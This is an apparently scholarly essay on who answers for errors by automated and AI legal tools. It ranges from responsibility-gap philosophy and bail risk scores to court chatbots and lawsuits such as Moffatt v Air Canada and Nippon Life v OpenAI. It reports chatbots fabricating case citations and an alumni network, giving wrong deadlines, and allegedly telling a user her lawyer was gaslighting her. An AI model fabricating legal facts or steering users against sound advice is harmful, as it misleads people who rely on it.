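Thompson also recommends describing the harm more exactly. It may be impossible to name who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but much easier to find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions on the well. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that in principle no individual is responsible.

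Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone who deserves it, the total blame may look very small compared with the damage. But this also happens outside organisations, and blame for carelessness doesn't have to be proportional to the harm. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds is equally careless whether they kill a cyclist or get home safely.

### Machines that learn on the job

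Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a more radical argument:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. Some machines change their own rules after they go into use, in response to whatever they meet there.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular case.
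4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case, and nor is anyone else.

Matthias explains that an operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. Everyday objects have an unwritten manual. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

No manual can specify everything a machine will do if the machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such mistakes in advance, because the system learns by making them. Matthias thinks that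 society will not give up these machines, so people must find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility, both morally and legally.

The argument is easy to abuse. According to Cooper and colleagues, programmers have long called their mistakes "bugs" to make them sound like natural hazards. Some errors in statistical systems are unavoidable, so the maker of a tool that is supposed to be 94% accurate can describe any single error as one of the expected 6%, even one caused by careless design or out-of-date data. Blaming the computer is no better. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes the death but has no intentions.

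John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds that victims and the public will still want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. One danger is that an institution will satisfy the demand for punishment by scapegoating someone, most obviously the nearest official, who is already in the moral crumple zone.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The court examples here are invented.

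| Gap | What is missing | Example from a court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | A court jails a defendant because of a forecast that turns out wrong, although everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to each other | A probation officer cannot tell a defendant why her risk went from medium to high |
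| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a forum | A parliamentary committee asks why detentions have risen, and only a contractor's analysts know |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A developer works only on accuracy and never asks what happens to people with high scores |

Only the culpability gap is about blame. The other gaps are failures that people can often put right, though the word "gap" can make them sound inevitable. For instance, a court could refuse to buy a score unless the contract gave it access to the formula. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a complicated bureaucracy can produce gaps without any learning system. The Horizon software in Post Office branches was not AI, yet subpostmasters spent years trying to get an explanation for their shortfalls.

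*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (Gualdi and Cordella, 2021) identifies a dilemma in research on government AI. Some scholars hold that officials are not accountable because they do not fully control the system, while others hold them accountable anyway. Separating the gaps also helps with this dilemma, because officials can owe the public an explanation of a system without deserving blame for every error it makes.

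### Three replies

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. It argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. Court staff could certainly treat a score a little like a colleague, by questioning it, correcting it and no longer using it for cases it handles badly. This may improve the score, but it offers little to someone who has already been to jail because of it, and the program loses nothing when a court stops using it. Tigard's argument is a good reason to expect our habits of holding people responsible to change, but it only weakly supports the claim that someone deserves blame for every harm.

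A better reply is that someone may be to blame for deciding to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander can be culpable for knowingly using an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians. The same could be true of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions. By the same reasoning, a chief judge who adopts a risk score without testing it on local defendants could be to blame for its errors.

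Whether this works depends on whether it is enough to foresee errors in general. Matthias thinks it isn't, and in a footnote he dismisses statistics such as "97% of elevators" performing close to their best because they don't guarantee that a particular elevator will work. Thompson's test for senior officials suggests that it is enough, since it requires them to anticipate only the kind of mistake.

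Thompson's test suits an institution that decides thousands of cases better. Suppose a score puts 1,000 defendants a year in its top band, and 40% of them would miss a hearing if the court released them. A court that detains the whole band will jail about 600 people a year who would have turned up. Nobody can say which 600 they are, so each error is unforeseeable in Matthias's sense. But whoever decided to detain everyone in the band could have worked out the number beforehand, and has to justify jailing that many people.

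Some policies of this kind may be justified even though a few errors will remain for which no one is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that such errors are nothing new. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as feasible. Careful judges also sometimes release people who go on to commit crimes.

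Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did everything reasonable when the public would disagree. The objection is especially strong in criminal justice, where a legislature, rather than engineers, should decide how many people a court may jail unnecessarily to prevent one missed hearing.

The third reply is that people can have a duty to repair harm without being to blame for it. Germany, for example, generally compensates people who were held before trial and then acquitted, whether or not an official was at fault. A fund could do the same for people jailed because of a faulty score. They would get money sooner, and nobody would have to prove who was careless.

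Compensation becomes a problem when it is the only response. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company may simply pay, and that a liability scheme does not penalise risky conduct that causes no provable harm. A court could also keep using a bad score for years while a compensation fund paid the people harmed by the score.

### The child allowance and a learned score

Neither argument fits the invented legal aid case well, in which the software left out an allowance for a child. Matthias's does not apply at all, since he writes that errors in a conventional program are "always errors of the programmer" and that people can always find and fix them. The first "always" is too strong, because a programmer may faithfully code a rule that the ministry wrote badly, but in this case the programmer had the right rule and left part of it out. Software firms normally keep a record of changes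 to their code, which would show who wrote the faulty code and perhaps who approved it.

The problem of many hands seems a more promising argument for blaming no one, because half a dozen people were involved, but it is much weaker if we break the harm into parts, as Thompson advises. The programmer is to blame for the omission, and the manager for the weak tests and the time limit, even if each person's share of the blame seems small compared with 1,500 wrong refusals a year.

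Even when software follows fixed rules, the person who wrote the code is not always at fault, as with the Legal Aid Agency's out-of-date calculator. If nobody's job includes updating a calculator, the mistake is leaving that job unassigned, which a manager can fix in an afternoon by assigning it.

Blame is harder to assign when a risk score is learned from data. For example, a firm might train a model on 200,000 old cases in which people who often changed address tended to miss hearings, so the model gives such people higher risk scores. A woman who has moved three times in a year to escape a violent partner gets a high score, and a judge detains her for five weeks, although she would have come to court.

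No programmer wrote a rule that moving house is suspicious. The pattern may be correct on average, and in a large neural network it may be spread over thousands of numbers, so nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The police recorded her addresses, the firm chose the data, the court bought the score and the judge read it, so all of them contributed. Both arguments therefore have some basis in this case.

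Matthias's lift keeps learning while it carries passengers, but a supplier can fix the weights of a risk score before a court uses it. The supplier can then test the finished score on thousands of past cases, including those of people who moved to a refuge. If the score is a short list of weighted factors, anyone with access to the list can read it. A supplier that never ran such tests was careless in an ordinary way, and so was a court that never asked for the results.

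Suppose instead that the supplier ran the tests and warned the court about frequent movers, and that the judge asked the woman about her addresses and still had good grounds to think she might not return. Then perhaps nobody is to blame for her five weeks in jail. This is a culpability gap, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described and much like the gap left when judges make honest mistakes without software.

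The woman's case would probably never appear in a list of errors, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court voluntarily. If the court had released her and she had disappeared, the mistake would have been obvious. Whoever sets the threshold for a high score will therefore hear far more about wrongful releases than about needless detentions, and so has a reason to set the threshold too low.

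### Forbid it, control it or appoint someone

Matthias considered it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would ban some uses of AI in courts. Regulation 20 forbids courts to use AI for risk scoring, whether to assess the risk of flight or reoffending, eligibility for bail, or the credibility of parties and witnesses. It also forbids them to use AI to predict the conduct of parties, accused people, witnesses or lawyers. No authority may relax these bans, even though the draft otherwise presumes in favour of responsible AI adoption and has a regulation called "Innovation over Restraint". If a court breaks the ban, a committee of judges can suspend the system.

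A ban makes it unnecessary to decide who is to blame for a bad score, but the draft's definition of AI leaves gaps. It covers systems that infer and learn from data, and excludes most general-purpose software. The ban would probably not apply to a clerk who adds up points on a paper form, even if a statistician had derived the points from the same data.

The bigger weakness is that judges deciding bail still have to predict whether people will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions with data from New York City and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 42% without any increase in missed hearings. Judges may not follow an algorithm, so the simulation doesn't show how much a court would gain. But it suggests that a ban could keep some people in jail unnecessarily, and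 nobody could identify them either.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their version has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its staff and procedures, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and also knows that they may have to answer for it and is able to live up to that role.

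The legal aid system fails the tracking condition because it did not respond to the applicant's child, which was a reason to deduct 200. It also fails the tracing condition. The programmer could understand the software but had no dealings with applicants, while the caseworker answered for the refusal but did not understand the calculation. Tracing requires one person with both the knowledge and the role.

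The tracking condition applies to people and software together, so the detained woman's case could satisfy it even if the score took no account of violence, as long as the judge found out why she had moved and could act on it. For the same reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think an explainable algorithm is either necessary or sufficient. A judge who knows that the score is unreliable for people who move often may know enough without one. Even a perfect explanation comes too late if it arrives after five weeks.

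These conditions are more useful to someone designing a system than to a disciplinary body. Tracing requires "sufficient" knowledge, and reasonable people will disagree about how much that is. If nobody can meet the condition for a particular score, the natural conclusion is that courts should not use that score.

Thompson proposes that an organisation should appoint named people in advance to look for weaknesses in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If these people neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame for a resulting disaster, even when many others contributed to it.

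Assigning responsibility afterwards is much harder. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to blame individuals. Thompson reports that one of its co-chairs later said a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and to know the organisation well. He admits that these requirements conflict, since people often learn most from colleagues who have become friends. He also accepts the irony of adding more hands to solve a problem of many hands.

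India's draft similarly provides for a "Designated Officer", a judicial or court officer who would supervise, verify and "take responsibility for" the use of a particular AI tool. It would be unfair to hold the officer responsible without giving them time to test the tool, access to its records and the power to stop it.

For fixed-rule software, a named officer is probably the best of the three remedies, because the job is manageable. An officer would have found the legal aid bug by recalculating by hand the file of one parent entitled to the child allowance. An officer in charge of a risk score would have to follow hundreds of released defendants to learn whether its forecasts were accurate, and would still not know how the detained defendants would have behaved. It is fair to hold that officer responsible for the testing and for any warnings the court ignored, but not for every forecast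 that turns out wrong.

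## Who answers for legal help given by software

A named officer can oversee software that a court uses on its own cases. But many people turn to legal software before any judge or caseworker has their file, and nobody signs the advice it gives them. Suppose the parent in the invented legal aid case asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against the refusal. The chatbot answers 28 days, but the limit is 14, and she appeals on day 20. The appeal body correctly rejects her appeal as late. No official gave her the mistaken advice, and she can't appeal against it.

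A lawyer is trained to notice such a mistake and insured in case they miss it. The parent is the only person checking the chatbot's answer, and she asked because she didn't know the law.

Software that gives legal help includes chatbots that explain procedures and document generators that write letters, contracts and court papers. A few law firms now sell such drafting as a regulated service. Legal aid bodies can also use triage tools, which send some people who ask for help to a lawyer and others to a web page. GetAid, an Australian tool that assessed whether a case had a reasonable chance of success, could have done part of this sorting. Triage errors are especially hard to notice because people sent to a web page don't get a refusal letter. The legal aid body should answer for a triage tool much as it does for an eligibility calculator, because the body decides how strong a case must be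 before someone sees a lawyer.

### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System released a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), in January 2026, according to NACM's *Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). The court built it to answer questions from people without lawyers about probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. AVA searches the court's own documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Thomson Reuters says this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should make the answers more accurate.

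The team building AVA, the Alaska court system's chatbot, expected to finish in three months but needed more than 15. In Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* (2026), a consultant on the project blames the delay on the checking it required. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, wanted AVA to be "100% accurate" and admitted that this was very difficult. In testing, the chatbot sometimes went beyond its source documents. When the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though Slashdot reported that the state has none.

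The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid, the company that developed AVA with the court, made corrections. The full test took too long to run and mark, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 key questions for continued checks, according to Court Leader (2026).

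Fifteen questions are enough to check whether an update has broken something important, but too few to show that a chatbot is accurate. A chatbot that gets 18% of all questions wrong would answer every question in a random set of 15 correctly about one time in 20. With 91 questions, a chatbot with an error rate of about 3% would have the same chance of a perfect score. The real uncertainty is greater, because staff chose the questions and users will ask things that nobody thought of.

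Thomson Reuters reports that the developers of another legal chatbot reached 99% accuracy. Even at that rate, if people had 10,000 conversations with it in a year, about 100 would go wrong, and the people affected would have no obvious way of knowing.

### A lawyer answers

When a lawyer uses AI, the law clearly holds the lawyer responsible. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), one of England's most senior judges, held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or go to court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which Sharp compared to relying on a trainee's work.

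She and another judge were dealing with two cases. In the first, Frederick Ayinde was challenging his local council's failure to give him temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to prepare them and never explained convincingly where they came from. In the judges' view, either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court. They referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because there were doubts about how well others had supervised her.

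In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court without checking them. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. One of the fakes was a supposed decision by the judge handling the application. The client took the blame, but Sharp held that his mistakes did not excuse the solicitor.

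English courts can respond to false citations by publicly criticising the lawyer, making them pay the costs the other side wasted, referring them to a regulator, or starting contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison. Deliberately misleading a court can also be a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Carelessness alone is not contempt, but Sharp warned that public criticism by itself would rarely be enough. She also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and said courts would ask about those steps in future cases. This makes it harder for a firm to put all the blame on its most junior lawyer.

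The ruling is strict even with lawyers who serve the poor. Ayinde's solicitors worked for Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity that had not been checking its barristers' citations. Another judge had already ordered the centre and the barrister to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp accepted that the centre had few resources, but thought this made it "all the more important that professional standards are maintained". Sharp referred its chief executive to the solicitors' regulator because he had done too little after the council warned him.

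The duty is easy to meet, though it may sound harsh. Anyone can look up a case for free on the National Archives website, and the law centre now checks every citation. Sharp said in June 2025 that free AI tools could not do reliable legal research, and the tools have improved a good deal since then. The duty doesn't depend on how often the tools are wrong, because a lawyer who looks up every case will find fakes even when they are rare.

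People who represent themselves have no such protection. Sharp described a taxpayer who gave a tribunal nine fake decisions that supported her case, and who had never heard of the free websites where she could have checked them. A former solicitor lost his own appeal because he cited 25 nonexistent cases. If software misleads someone without a lawyer, that person may be the only one who suffers consequences.

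### A regulated firm answers

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to offer regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield started by helping businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm* reported that it charges as little as £2 for a letter asking for payment and £50 to file a claim.

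The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Like every regulated firm, Garfield must carry a minimum level of insurance to protect its clients. The system takes each step only after the client approves it, and it cannot suggest case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. Before authorising the firm, the SRA asked how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.

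Garfield's solicitors answer for work that software does, but they do not fit Elish's moral crumple zone well because they have far more control than the caseworker with four minutes a file. They can change the software, limit its tasks or stop selling it. They cannot read everything for long, however. A solicitor who charges £200 an hour earns £2 in 36 seconds, which is not enough time to check a letter against a client's invoices. At these prices, the solicitors' responsibility has to depend mostly on testing, samples and a narrow set of tasks. The SRA's requirement of closer supervision in the first phase suggests that it expects the same.

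The arrangement protects clients better than the people they sue. Garfield does not advise on the merits of a case, according to Legal Era, so a business could pay for a well-drafted claim that it is bound to lose. The customer being sued, who may also have no lawyer, would still have to respond. Cheap claims help a plumber with an unpaid bill, but they also make it cheaper to pursue people who owe nothing. If Garfield moves into claims about disrepair in rented housing, as it has considered, more of the benefit could go to tenants.

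### A business answers for its advertising

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", though it was not a law firm. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused it of failing to live up to that description. The FTC said DoNotPay had not tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them.

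ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, approved in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has good evidence.

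The order barely regulates the quality of the service. Two campaign groups asked the FTC to add requirements, including clear warnings about inaccurate advice and independent audits before and after a product's release. The FTC declined in its replies, published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), explaining that the order was aimed at the company's claims. DoNotPay must therefore have evidence before it makes strong claims about a document generator, but the order does not require it to test one that it advertises modestly.

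The remedies open to the parent with the wrong appeal deadline would depend on who gave it to her. If a solicitor had given her the deadline after asking an AI tool, she could complain to the regulator and claim the value of the lost appeal against the solicitor's insurance. She could do the same if she had been Garfield's client and the advice was part of its service. She might get back part of her subscription from a business like DoNotPay, but only if its advertising was misleading, and the provider of a free chatbot might owe her nothing.

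### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid paying for its chatbot's mistake by treating the chatbot as a separate party. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But according to another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, they could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, flew, then applied for the reduced fare and got no refund.

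In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. He understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

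The decision does not bind any court. It may also require less of other businesses than it appears to, because Air Canada's defence was weak. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, points out that the airline gave no evidence about how it had trained or tested the chatbot and apparently did not rely on a disclaimer. A company with good test records could argue that it had not been careless, even though its chatbot gave a wrong answer.

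If AVA gave a grieving relative the wrong probate deadline, part of Rivers's reasoning would apply. The court could not sensibly blame AVA, which is part of its service just as the chatbot was part of Air Canada's. But Rivers found that Air Canada had a duty to take care because it was selling a service to a consumer, whereas the court explains probate for free.

Liability doesn't always require a commercial relationship. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for giving advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract. A legal aid body that invites people to rely on its chatbot might therefore owe one. However, the bank in that case escaped liability because it had given its advice "without responsibility", so a clear warning on the screen could defeat the claim. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*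 page has an entry headed "Should I double check what AVA tells me?", whereas Air Canada apparently never raised the subject of checking with its customers.

In Alaska the claim would probably fail because the state's law on claims against it excludes those that arise out of misrepresentation. The relative would instead need the court to excuse the missed deadline, which courts cannot always do. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge's written order gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal, although the law allowed only 14. He filed after the 14 days but within the 17, and the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he was too late. A chatbot's wrong answer would not save such an appeal either.

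So *Moffatt* is a good guide to who is responsible for a public body's chatbot, but it may not give people a way to make that body pay. Governments could fix this fairly easily by accepting liability for careless errors in their own legal information and letting judges extend any deadline that an official source had misstated.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

General chatbots such as ChatGPT raise a harder problem because their makers did not build them mainly for legal work. On 4 March 2026 the American insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over what ChatGPT had done for Graciela Dela Torre, one of the insurer's former claimants.

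Dela Torre had settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, she then uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT replied that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, which contained at least one fabricated citation. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon Life wants $300,000 from OpenAI for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

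One of the claims in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving legal advice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that the case would be easy if a friend without a licence had done the same for Dela Torre, because the law exempts only people who represent themselves. The insurer relied on a nineteenth-century law about unlicensed persons, although Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services.

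OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, as quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her case could deal with any bad arguments. Air Canada took almost the opposite position when it treated its chatbot as a separate actor. OpenAI treats ChatGPT as something that cannot act at all, but both arguments move responsibility away from the company.

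OpenAI is surely right that ChatGPT is not a person, but that doesn't settle who drafted those papers in the legal sense. If the software didn't, either Dela Torre or OpenAI did. Kalish also finds it inconsistent for OpenAI to praise ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a program that merely predicts words.

Nippon Life's claim that OpenAI interfered with its contract looks weaker. The insurer has to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. ChatGPT had the lawyer's letter, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI knew what was in it. Nippon Life responds that OpenAI monitors conversations and designed the system that encouraged her. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* also attributes the fault to ChatGPT's design, because OpenAI did not build it to refuse when legal information turns into legal advice. The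 court had not ruled by early October.

A second lawsuit, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, is closer to *Moffatt*, because the person suing is a paying customer. The owner of a bridal design business in California subscribed to ChatGPT in 2025 and used it to write confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. In her July 2026 complaint, she alleges that the agreements were incomplete or inconsistent and left her designs vulnerable. She also asked ChatGPT to sign a contract promising to tell the truth, and it produced what it described as a binding electronic signature.

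The contract claim seems far-fetched, but the rest is more serious. She accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what ChatGPT could do and failing to warn her that its advice was unreliable. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the law professor Robin Feldman suggests that such cases depend on whether AI models are more like libraries or more like active advisers. The comparison with an adviser is better in both lawsuits, because a library doesn't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is wrong. Feldman adds that courts will also ask what warnings the company gave. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice only in October 2025, after much of the trouble in both cases.

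### Protection or the only help available

The argument for strict duties is that people who need legal help usually cannot judge its quality. An Illinois court made this argument in 1841, when it rejected a document signed by an unlicensed agent. Kalish quotes the court's view that licensing protects people against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". DoNotPay's subscribers could not have known that no lawyer had checked the product. Dela Torre is a stronger example if the allegations are true, because her lawyer had advised her correctly and the chatbot persuaded her to reject that advice.

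People also lose other protections when software replaces a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York let prosecutors use a defendant's conversations with an AI system, which included strategy material from his lawyers. LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, reports that the court found the conversations were not legally privileged. Strict duties also protect opponents. Nippon Life says it spent $300,000 defending itself in a case it had already settled, and an individual who faced 60 filings could be ruined.

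The case against strict duties is that most people who ask a chatbot about the law would not otherwise consult a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that Americans on low incomes got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A rule that makes chatbots refuse legal questions would leave many of these people without help. Licensing laws have also not always served the public. Kalish explains that several states once let almost anyone practise law, and that lawyers later faced competition from corporations and unlicensed individuals. Lawyers had a business reason to want those competitors kept out.

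Demand for AI help is plainly large. In two studies cited by Kalish, detection software flagged writing as AI-generated in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. These figures don't show whether the help does people any good. To find out, researchers would have to compare the results of similar people with and without a chatbot, counting those who gave up as well as those who filed.

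A court that waits for its software to be 100% accurate may send people to something worse. In Alaska, the team spent an extra year trying to make AVA perfect, and during that year people dealing with a dead parent's house could not use it. They still had the court's forms and web pages, but some of them presumably asked ChatGPT, which nobody had tested on Alaskan probate.

The most reasonable duties are those a careful provider can meet while still offering the service. Checking a citation takes minutes, so there is no good reason to relax *Ayinde* for charities. A company that sells legal documents can afford to have lawyers test a sample and publish the error rate, as the FTC could have required DoNotPay to do. But if every answer required a law licence, a general chatbot could comply only by refusing to answer. It would be fairer to make developers pay for errors that ordinary testing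 would have caught, and to expect more of a chatbot when the stakes are obvious. Dela Torre's lawyer had written that her case was closed for good. A chatbot given that letter should at least have told her to get a second opinion before she dismissed him.

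## Does the human reviewer control the outcome?

Courts and legal aid bodies usually have a judge or caseworker review the software's output, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about the law have nobody to check the answer. Much of the argument about responsibility depends on what that reviewer does. If reviewers simply approve the output, it is unfair to blame them for the result, because whoever chose and designed the software effectively made the decision. If they often override it, their own choices explain much of the outcome.

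Researchers have studied human review of automated recommendations most closely in American criminal courts, where they can partly check a decision against whether the defendant later missed a hearing or was arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the tools, and the review found no evidence that judges use them as a mental shortcut.

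The review separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool could predict well, and better than a judge, without changing any decisions, because the judge can ignore it.

The tools are also fairly weak predictors. Researchers often measure how likely a tool is to give a higher risk score to a random person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to a random person who doesn't. On this measure, a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six tools used before trial got between 0.64 and 0.73, according to an earlier review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. At 0.7, a tool ranks three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order, so a judge who overrides it is not necessarily being stubborn.

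### Four judges with the same tool

The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the tool's recommendation, is the easiest thing to measure but a poor guide to who controls the outcome. In this invented example, four judges each decide the same 100 bail cases, and the tool's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them.

| Judge | Use of the tool | Overrides | Tool's errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions |
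| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Accepts every recommendation without reading the file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | Never looks at it, but weighs the same facts in the same way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | Overrides it well | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| D | Overrides it badly | 20 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A judge's override rate doesn't show whether the judge controls the outcome or improves it. Two hypothetical judges, A and B, agree with a tool in every case, but A follows its recommendations and B decides independently. If the court switched the tool off, B's decisions would stay the same. Two other judges, C and D, each override the tool in 20 of 100 cases, and the tool alone would make 20 errors. C's overrides reduce the errors to 10, while D's increase them to 30. D does little better than a judge who overrode 20 cases at random, who would on average correct four errors and make 16 new ones.

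A researcher can tell A from B only by knowing what the judge would have decided without the tool, and C from D only by knowing which decisions were right.

A judge like Judge B could plausibly exist. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's rulings with a few yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, these questions reproduced at least 85% of the rulings, after the researchers set aside cases that no simple rule could explain. The study did not test a risk tool, but a score built from the same facts would match many of these rulings even if the magistrate never saw it.

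The researchers read a sample of records from the cases the magistrates set aside and found data errors, charges in other counties that were missing from the database, and personal circumstances that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had entered as data. A human reviewer is supposed to catch these things. But the magistrates often disagreed with each other. One magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

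### Kentucky's judges drift back

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. It also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases.

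In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporter. Total releases rose only slightly even at first, presumably because many defendants had been able to pay bail before the change.

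A comparison over time cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of the law's other changes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) isolates the effect of the tool's recommendation. Even before the law, court staff telephoned the judge to report whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation without changing how risk was calculated. If judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because they already had that information.

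For defendants who were not high-risk, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. Albright estimated this from about 131,000 decisions made from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. In another version of the paper, Albright estimates an increase of 30–40% for borderline cases.

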